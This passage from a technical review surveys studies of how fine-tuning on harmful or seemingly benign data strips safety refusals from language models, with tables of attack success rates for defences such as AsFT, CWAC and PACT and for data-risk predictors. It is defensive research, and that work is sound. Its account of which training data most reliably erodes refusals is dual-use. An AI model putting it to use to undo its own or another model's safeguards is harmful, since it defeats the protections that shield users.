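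Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction. The average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.0006 for harmful updates and 0.0085 for random ones. The figure for random updates is puzzlingly high, since two random directions in a single matrix of 16.8 million weights typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0002.

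The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 10% harmful examples mixed into the training data for four tasks. The average share of harmful answers fell from 35.5% with ordinary SFT to 6.9% with AsFT, while average task performance rose from 63.1% to 65.6%. In a news-classification test on four models, the share of harmful answers fell from 43.1% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.8%.

It isn't clear how much the alignment direction contributes to this. The paper defines the projection onto it as d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ. If d is a square, invertible matrix of weight differences, the projection is the identity matrix, and the penalty is zero for every update. If d is one long vector of differences, the penalty applies to every direction except one. For a matrix of 16.8 million weights, this is practically the same as a plain squared-distance penalty.

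On the second reading, the ablation is also uninformative. Yang and colleagues found that penalising movement along the alignment direction instead didn't reduce harmful answers, but a penalty on one direction out of millions could hardly have had much effect. A run that penalised plain squared distance would show whether the chosen direction helps.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for AsFT. The models were trained on maths problems with 10% harmful examples, then tested on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. AsFT lowered the attack success rate from 77.0% to 7.0% for Llama-3.2-1B, but for Llama-3.1-8B the rate was higher with AsFT (95.0%) than without it (87.0%). These are competitors' tests and may not use the best settings for AsFT. Still, if the penalty needs careful tuning for each model, it is not a reliable way to preserve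 safety.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting only the weights or only the activations is not enough, because fine-tuning can still change the other. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.5 received an activation of 4 and contributed 2. If fine-tuning lowers the weight to 0.4 and the activation to 3, the contribution falls to 1.2. To a first approximation, the change in activation accounts for a drop of 0.5 and the change in weight for a drop of 0.4.

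Their argument that both constraints are necessary holds only for one layer considered alone. For a given prompt, activations change only when earlier weights change, so fixing every weight in the model would also fix the activations. The argument is stronger for small weight changes, because their effects can accumulate over many layers.

Their method, CWAC, records the inputs that certain matrices receive when the safety-tuned model refuses harmful requests. It then removes the part of each update that would change the matrix's response to those inputs, but doesn't limit how far the weights can move. For example, if a harmful request produces the inputs (2, 1), changing the two weights by (1, −2) has no effect on the output, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Making that change a hundred times larger would still have no effect.

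This protection weakens if earlier layers change and the inputs are no longer (2, 1). CWAC therefore adds a penalty on activations. It identifies features linked to refusal using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. The penalty keeps the refusal features close to their original values on a set of harmful requests.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested four models on sentiment, news classification and maths. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

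| Model | Harmful answers, SFT | Harmful answers, CWAC | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 10.8% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 9.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 10.1% | 90.7% | 91.6% |

Each constraint alone also reduced harmful answers, but combining them worked best on all four models. The benefit shrank under heavier training. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 68% of answers were harmful with CWAC, compared with 80% with ordinary SFT.

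This study's comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than its absolute figures, which are hard to compare with those from other studies. After ordinary SFT, Llama-2-7B reaches 70.8% on GSM8K in this study, but 24.8% in Alssum and colleagues' experiments and 23.8% in Yang and colleagues'. After training on clean news data, the chat version gives harmful answers to 45.3% of requests in this study and 2.4% in the AsFT study.

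### Constraining predictions on safety-related tokens

Wang and colleagues constrain the model's predictions instead of its weights. They first had a safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B refuse harmful requests and compared its token probabilities with the base model's. The 50 tokens whose probability rose most on average included "I", "cannot" and "provide". Raising the scores of these tokens in the base model cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had almost no effect.

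Their method, PACT, penalises the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for these 50 tokens, with more weight on the tokens whose probability safety tuning had raised most. The table shows results after fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, with attack success measured on HarmBench.

| Model and task | Attack success, SFT | Attack success, PACT | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, PACT |
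|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 87.0% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 77.0% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, maths | 86.0% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 79.8% |

This improvement came mainly from changing the input given to the safe model when it made the predictions to be matched. On the news task, a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, weighting the tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and changing the safe model's input lowered it to 10.5%.

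During training, a model predicts each token of an answer from the request and the tokens before it. If the training answer is harmful, the safe model is given the beginning of a harmful answer and tends to continue it, so matching its predictions does little to preserve refusal. PACT blends in predictions that the safe model makes without the request, which Wang and colleagues found to be a more reliable safety signal. The final version also reduces this blending later in the answer, which raised attack success on HarmBench slightly, to 13.5%, but lowered it on another test.

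### Limits on outputs and limits on weights

A limit on outputs can guarantee something that a distance limit can't. Suppose the safe model refuses a particular request 99% of the time, and the KL divergence from its distribution over whole answers to the fine-tuned model's is at most 0.05. If the fine-tuned model refuses with probability q, then

0.99 log(0.99/q) + 0.01 log(0.01/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.05

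which means that q must be at least 0.92. This holds however far the weights have moved, but only for the request on which the divergence was measured. The same restriction applies to Abba and colleagues' prior on predictive divergence, which would miss a change confined to harmful requests if the target inputs were maths problems.

The experiments are consistent with this reasoning. In Wang and colleagues' news test, the KL penalty on the whole vocabulary (73.0% attack success) did no better than AsFT (70.5%). Harmful text contaminated both the training answers and the safe model's predictions on them. DER, which matches the safe model's outputs on actual refusals, did much better than EWC in the continual-learning comparison.

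Lu and colleagues give the clearest evidence about where to apply a limit. Their method keeps the final hidden state on eight harmful requests close to its original value. With 10% harmful examples in the training data, it reduced harmful answers from an average of 70.7% to 5.7% over four tasks, while task performance went from 78.1% to 78.2%. Lisa, which combines safety examples with a penalty on weight movement, left 52.5% of answers harmful. When Lu and colleagues applied their penalty to a single earlier layer instead, between 56% and 77% of answers were still harmful, evidently because later layers could undo what the penalty had preserved.

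This comparison separates the effect of the layer from the effect of having harmful requests to train on. Neither this comparison nor the main PACT evaluation measures over-refusal, which is worth checking because DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests. Lisa's results vary widely between studies, so a ranking based on any one study is uncertain. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Lisa kept attack success between 1.2% and 6.6%.

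Keeping the weights close to the safety-tuned model helps when the limit is tight enough even for the directions in which small changes most affect safety, or when the training data only weakly discourage refusal. EWC cut attack success from 6.2% to 1.6% after sentiment training but lowered accuracy by about three points. The protection is least reliable when the data reward harmful answers and training runs long enough to weaken refusal despite the limit. If a customer has some harmful requests to test with, the evidence better supports constraining the model's answers to those requests than constraining its weights.

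## What predicts the loss of safety better than distance?

Refusals can disappear while the distance from the safety-tuned weights hardly changes, as in Lu and colleagues' penalised run. A better predictor must therefore account for the direction in which the weights move, or for the training data. The best-tested predictor scores each training example by the direction in which it would push the weights. Comparing these scores usually shows which of two sets of examples will do more damage, but it doesn't predict the attack success rate.

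### Why a random update should be harmless

Springer and colleagues begin with an argument that fine-tuning on harmless data should leave safety intact. They assume that a safety behaviour is highly sensitive to weight changes in only d directions, the leading eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix, which span the sensitive subspace. If fine-tuning changes a model's n weights in a random direction, the expected share of the change's squared length inside this subspace is d/n.

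With d at 1,000 and n at eight billion, the share is one in eight million. If the 1,000 directions are equally sensitive and all others have no effect, a random update does on average one eight-millionth as much harm as an equally long update inside the subspace.

Springer and colleagues use this as a null model, a baseline that they expect the evidence to contradict. The evidence does contradict it. Ordinary instruction data can destroy refusal within 100 examples, the amount of damage depends heavily on the task, and real updates have high leverage. Springer and colleagues explain that the task gives the updates a structure that random directions lack, and that the Fisher matrix changes as the weights move.

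### How training can bend into the sensitive subspace

If the fine-tuning gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace from the start, the weights move into that subspace in proportion to training time t, and the safety loss grows with t². Springer and colleagues focus more on tasks whose gradient initially points almost entirely outside it.

The theory, called the Alignment Instability Condition, has three parts. Sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions. The initial fine-tuning gradient must have almost no component in those directions. The gradient must then turn toward them as training proceeds, which is called curvature coupling and is measured by a number γ.

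A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let x be an ordinary weight and y a weight that matters for safety, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = −x − xy

At the start, changing y doesn't affect this loss, so gradient descent moves only x. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the loss, so training starts to move y. Suppose the safety loss is 50y², which corresponds to a Fisher entry of 100 for y and zero for x. With very small steps, training proceeds as follows.

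| Time t | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Doubling the time roughly doubles x, quadruples y and multiplies the safety loss by 16. Removing the sensitive part of the first gradient would not reduce this loss, because that part is zero, but blocking changes to y at every step would prevent all of the loss here. In a real model the sensitive directions may also rotate, so the defence would have to keep recalculating them.

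### The t⁴ law

The same pattern follows for any smooth fine-tuning loss. Let g be its gradient at the starting weights and H its matrix of second derivatives. After a short time t of gradient descent, the weight change is approximately

−tg + (t²/2)Hg

The second part of the condition makes the contribution of the first term to the sensitive subspace negligible. The third part says that the contribution of the second term, once weighted by sensitivity, is at least γt²/2. The safety loss is half the square of the weighted drift, so it is at least

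½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the two-weight example γ is 10, and the formula gives 0.02 at t = 0.2, as in the table.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, near the starting weights. The main version also keeps the sensitive subspace fixed. An appendix allows it to rotate, provided the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation. Adam could break the second part of the condition, because its first steps would move y as far as x even if the gradient for y were tiny. The drift would then grow with t from the beginning.

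The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss is an approximation, and Springer and colleagues subtract an error term of order t³ from their lower bound. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (100 times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing. The two-weight example avoids this only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. The law needs a further assumption about the error term to apply in general.

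The experiments also didn't measure t⁴ growth. Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is concentrated and whether a score based on it tracks harmfulness, but they didn't follow the safety loss over training time. They didn't estimate γ either, and they call estimating it computationally prohibitive. They suggest t⁴ growth explains why refusals seem to collapse suddenly, but t² growth could look just as sudden if refusals fail once the loss passes some threshold, as the safety-basin experiments suggest. One could test this directly by plotting the safety loss against the number of steps, both on logarithmic scales, and checking whether the slope is nearer 2 or 4.

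### Is sensitivity really concentrated?

Springer and colleagues tested the first part of their condition by calculating gradients for 100 safe answers, compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and building a Fisher matrix from the results. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix, partly because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

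Guo and colleagues provide a better comparison because they applied the same procedure to 100 refusals and 100 science questions. For refusals, the strongest direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity in the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for science questions. Refusal does seem more concentrated than other abilities, but only by a factor of about two.

Guo and colleagues also found that training changes this sensitivity a great deal. Safety tuning reduced the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, while fine-tuning on science questions raised it 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning introduces fragility in the route from recognising harm to refusing.

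The change in curvature may be a symptom of lost refusals rather than their cause. The Fisher matrix uses the gradient of the log probability of a refusal, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain to refuse. If the model can only refuse or answer, the squared gradient with respect to the refusal logit is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusal. Raising p from 50% to 95% reduces it a hundredfold. The flattening could therefore mean only that the model had learned to refuse, and the later sharpening only that it had become less likely to refuse.

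### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues turn the theory into a predictor by calculating ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and F is the Fisher matrix for safe answers. They calculate it separately for each weight matrix, in compressed form, and call the result the overlap score. It is twice the Fisher approximation of the safety loss.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on seven datasets. Three datasets were ordinary, three were what the researchers call seemingly benign, and one consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Alpaca Top 100, one of the seemingly benign datasets, contains 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. A language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

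| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Maths, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
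| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for bad advice and harmful answers than for the three ordinary datasets. But Alpaca Top 100 had a score similar to those of the ordinary datasets, even though it did about as much damage as the bad advice. A customer would most need a warning about this dataset, because anyone reading the other three damaging datasets could see that something was wrong with them.

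Low overlap didn't guarantee safety either. Training on ordinary maths problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice. Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new strong directions that the original Fisher matrix doesn't cover, but they didn't test this. Their statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is slightly wrong, since Llama's harmfulness fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or maths.

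The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so distance alone could explain part of its success. A comparison with squared length alone would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report one.

Springer and colleagues say the score needs only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. However, their calculation requires the finished weight change, so the score can forecast a model's behavior before safety testing but not before fine-tuning. Once the model is fine-tuned, sending it a few hundred harmful requests would test its safety directly.

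### Scoring examples by direction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, predict the loss of safety at an earlier stage by scoring the training examples. They first build two reference directions in weight space. The danger direction is the weight change from SFT on 3,000 unsafe examples, and the safety direction is the change from DPO on 10,000 safety comparisons.

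Each example in the user's data gets a risk score based on the weight change that a single gradient step on it would cause. The score is the sum, over all weight matrices, of the change's cosine similarity with the danger direction minus its cosine similarity with the safety direction. For instance, a matrix where the similarities are 0.02 with danger and −0.01 with safety adds 0.03 to the score.

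To test the score, they ranked the examples in two instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, and drew five subsets of 1,000 examples from different parts of the ranking. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each subset with LoRA. The table shows the attack success rates for the danger direction built from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and unsafe answers.

| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
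|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

There were 12 such rankings, including those for a second danger direction, and attack success fell at every step in 10 of them. A random ranking would do this about once in 120 tries. Rankings from five competing methods did so in 2 of 30 cases. The results have no error bars, so small differences between neighbouring subsets mean little, but the difference between the first and last subsets is far larger than the variation Cao and colleagues saw between random seeds.

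A reward model that rates each example's safety from its text produced an average gap of 44 percentage points between the riskiest and safest subsets, compared with 50 for the direction-based score. The reward model was much worse at ordering the subsets in between, but rating the text may be nearly as good as calculating gradients if the goal is only to remove the worst examples.

The rankings also carried over between models. Scores computed on Llama-3.1-8B ordered the subsets correctly for Qwen3-8B, and scores from Qwen3-8B did so for Llama and for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. A customer could therefore score data on a small model before training a large one. Scores from LoRA gradients also worked for full fine-tuning, though attack success there ranged only from 10.7% to 2.6%. Individual weights in Llama and Qwen don't correspond to one another, so the shared rankings must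 depend on something about the examples. The level of damage didn't carry over. The subset ranked safest left Llama with an attack success rate of 28.0% when the scores came from Qwen, compared with 4.7% when they came from Llama itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues first search for weights where small changes have a large effect on safety, then calculate the gradients there instead of at the released weights. The search requires its own safety tests, so the method takes more preparation than calculating its simple formula alone. With less sensitive weights, the gap between the riskiest and safest subsets of Dolly fell from 69 to 37 points.

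They also tracked the weights during fine-tuning. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, most of the drift happened early, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, and the safety score dropped below 1. This pattern fits a threshold better than drift that accelerates with t². But it doesn't directly test the t⁴ law, because a danger direction isn't the same as the sensitive subspace.

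Drift along a danger direction may not be specific to danger. The unsafe examples teach a model to answer harmful requests, but like Dolly and Alpaca, they also teach it to answer requests in general. The safety direction came from DPO, so it would share less with ordinary SFT regardless of safety. A third direction, built by SFT on harmless answers, would show how much of the drift is common to all SFT.

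### Harmless answers to requests the model would refuse

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) look at how the response in a training example differs from the one the model would normally give. Training a model to answer harmless requests it would normally refuse teaches it to replace refusals with answers, just as harmful training data do. They tested whether the model then does the same with harmful requests.

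In their clearest experiment, they took 100 harmless Alpaca examples and made four versions of each request that Llama-3.1-8B was progressively more likely to refuse, keeping the answers the same. This gave four datasets of 100 examples, and they trained the model on each for 250 steps with the same settings and random seed.

They measured a model's tendency to refuse by its refusal loss, the average negative log probability per token of a fixed refusal sentence. A loss of 0.26 means that the model gives the sentence's tokens a typical probability of 77%, and a loss of 1.19 corresponds to 30%. The last column shows the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of answers to 520 harmful requests after training.

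| Dataset | Refusal loss before training | Requests refused before training | Harm score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The model scored 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on the original requests. Since the answers, dataset size and training settings were the same, the differences must come from the requests. This is the cleanest design of the experiments on training data, although it has only four datasets, one model and one random seed.

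Calculating the refusal loss before training takes little compute and no gradients, but the result can mislead. In a separate comparison of nine datasets, where different features of the requests triggered the refusals, the initial refusal rate was almost unrelated to later attack success (a rank correlation of 0.10). Wang, Hu and colleagues think a model can sometimes learn a narrow exception for the training requests and keep refusing others, but they have no way to tell in advance whether it will.

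Refused requests do not explain all the damage from harmless data either. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 2% of the requests in Alpaca Top 100, yet training on the set raised its harm score to 1.59 on the same test.

Their comparison of weight changes shows that an overall direction can reveal little. In one type of attention matrix, the change from training on one set of harmful data had a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the change from the often-refused requests and 0.29 with the change from the original harmless requests. For a second harmful dataset, the similarities were 0.14 and 0.11. The gaps were larger among the 5% of weights where the two harmless runs differed most, at 0.23 against 0.20 for the first dataset and 0.13 against 0.04 for the second. This supports the suspicion that much of the movement along a danger direction is common to all fine-tuning.

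### Gradient size

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a simpler property, the length of each example's gradient. A long gradient means that training on the example pushes the model to change a lot. They found that many examples with long gradients have short answers, where the safety-tuned model would have written much more.

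In one experiment, two models were fine-tuned on 3,000 Dolly examples, selected in three ways. Attack success for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.4% after training on the examples with the longest gradients, 12.7% after random examples and 5.8% after examples with gradients of medium length. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%, in the same order.

The differences were less certain when they trained on four tasks one after another, selecting 20% of the examples in each batch. The table shows attack success averaged over the four stages and three random seeds, with the standard deviation.

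| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Medium gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% ± 13.6 | 31.1% ± 14.3 | 10.2% ± 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% ± 22.5 | 31.9% ± 23.3 | 18.3% ± 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% ± 7.7 | 11.8% ± 5.8 | 6.0% ± 5.4 |

For Llama, random selection also produced nearly half of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and the rest was smaller than the spread. That spread partly comes from differences between the four training stages, so it isn't a margin of error, but it makes the Llama result hard to interpret. Llama's result was clearer on HarmBench, at 27.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, 17.2% for random selection and 5.0% for medium gradients. Selecting the shortest gradients was safer still on the original test for all three models, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower.

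Clipping gradients, which limits their length during training, lowered attack success for Qwen2.5-7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the particular examples matter, not the size of the updates. But they trained with a version of Adam, whose rescaling undoes much of the effect of clipping, so the comparison with random selection is better evidence.

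The direction-based experiments cast doubt on gradient length as a general measure of risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that long gradients biased their score toward examples with short answers, which weren't always the most damaging. When they stopped dividing each weight change by its length, the gap between the riskiest and safest subsets fell from 69 to 13 points, and the third subset became the most damaging.

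Choosing data by its gradients may also matter less when training is heavy. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples whose gradients conflicted most with safety, those whose gradients conflicted least, and random ones. All three sets caused comparable damage. They conclude that gradient conflict can be sufficient for safety to collapse but isn't necessary. Their main runs used full fine-tuning, while most of the experiments that found large differences between examples used LoRA. A forecast based on data alone would therefore miss some of the risk from the training method.

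### Do models rebound toward pretraining?

The data-based predictors don't explain why refusals are easier to lose than other behaviour. An influential early explanation was that further training tends to return the model to its pretrained behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a program that compresses all its training data together. When the model is trained on new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a million times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen a million times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

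They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one, and safety tuning is the weak spring. The theorem behind the comparison assumes that the data follow a particular distribution. It also treats the model as if it had trained on all the datasets at once, whereas real models train on them in sequence, with the safety data near the end.

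Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer but became less safe after the unsafe training. Safety fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was steeper for larger Qwen models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, although the amount of pretraining varied only from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that they didn't test the effect throughout pretraining and safety tuning.

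Later results support the idea that fine-tuned models partly return to their pretrained behavior. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models' outputs with those of the pretrained and safety-tuned versions. After training on long-gradient examples, Qwen2.5-7B had a KL divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the safety-tuned one. After training on medium-gradient examples, the divergences were 0.18 and 0.17, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B shifted the same way, but even after training on long-gradient examples it was much closer to the safety-tuned model (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51).

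The evidence from the weights is weaker. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether gradients pointed from the safety-tuned weights back toward the pretrained ones, using the 1,000 weights that safety tuning had changed most in each part of the model. The average cosine similarity for long and medium gradients was 0.119 and 0.104 in one part of Qwen's last layer, and 0.104 and 0.102 in one part of Llama's last layer. They found no effect in the middle layers of either model.

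Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without referring to the amount of pretraining data. Let p be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force on p is

−pA + (1 − p)B

where A measures how narrowly the model's safe answers are concentrated on a few tokens, and B does the same for its unsafe answers. Both are sums of squared probabilities. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, with A = 0.5 because its refusals nearly all begin the same way, and B = 0.1. The force is −0.44. If its refusals were as varied as its other answers, so that A was also 0.1, the force would be only −0.08.

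The training data add a second force, which can strengthen or oppose the first. The equation works in both directions, so a model that nearly always gives unsafe answers should also be easy to make safe. Huang and colleagues observed reversals in experiments on safety, on sentiment, and on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. They also found that models relearned safe behaviour faster the second time, which fits the recovery that Guo and colleagues achieved with ten safety examples. If a rebound can go either way, it doesn't have to be a return to pretrained behaviour. But the theory assumes that training on one example affects other examples in roughly the same way throughout fine-tuning.

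Alternatively, fine-tuning may leave the safety behaviour in place but make it less influential. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the prediction losses of six models before and after fine-tuning. The losses correlated at 0.77 to 0.995 across harmful texts, but only at −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary data. For one Llama 3 model, the pattern of curvature around the weights changed by 1.5% for harmful text and 20% for ordinary text.

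These measures can miss a loss of safety. If every harmful text became easier to predict by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1, but the model might have become much more likely to write such texts. The curvature measure is also a correlation, so a uniform elevenfold sharpening would not change it. The results suggest that fine-tuning preserves some of the structure around harmful text, but they can't show that it preserves refusal.

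### What each predictor needs

The rebound account explains a general weakness, but it can't predict which customer's data will do the most damage, because the sizes of the pretraining and safety datasets are the same for every customer. The other predictors can at least be compared on how well they predict this.

| Predictor | What it needs | When it is available | How well it did |
|---|---|---|---|
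| Overlap score | Safe answers, Fisher matrix, finished weight change | After training | Separated most datasets under full fine-tuning, missed one, unclear under LoRA |
| Direction-based score | Safe and unsafe reference runs, safety tests, one gradient per example | Before the customer's training | Correct order in 10 of 12 rankings, and in five transfer tests |
| Refusal loss | The customer's requests and a fixed refusal | Before training, without gradients | Correct order for four matched datasets, but a low refusal loss doesn't always mean damage |
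| Gradient length | One gradient per example | Before or during training | Helped on three models, with highly variable results for Llama |

The direction-based score has the strongest support for choosing between datasets. The refusal loss is an additional check that takes little compute, and it is particularly useful for customers whose requests sound dangerous but aren't, such as questions about medicines or computer security. No published formula converts either score into an attack success rate, and none of these studies tested its predictor against distance on the same runs.

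Only two of the predictors use information about individual weights that an exchangeable prior lacks. The Fisher matrix in the overlap score shows which weight changes would harm refusal, but not which changes will happen, since weights with high Fisher values usually moved only slightly more than others in the magnitude-alignment results. The gradients in the direction-based score help predict those changes because they indicate which way the customer's data will push each weight. The refusal loss and gradient length reduce each example to a single number, so they don't show which weights will change.

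A forecast could combine the two by calculating ΔᵀFΔ using a weight change predicted from a sample of the customer's data instead of the final weight change. In Bayesian terms, the gradients would give each weight's deviation its own expected value instead of zero, and the Fisher matrix would convert that deviation into expected harm. None of these studies tested such a forecast, and it would fail in the case that Springer and colleagues describe. In the two-weight example, the first gradient leaves y unchanged, so the predicted harm is zero. A short trial run would do better, because the sensitive weight has begun to move by t = 0.1.
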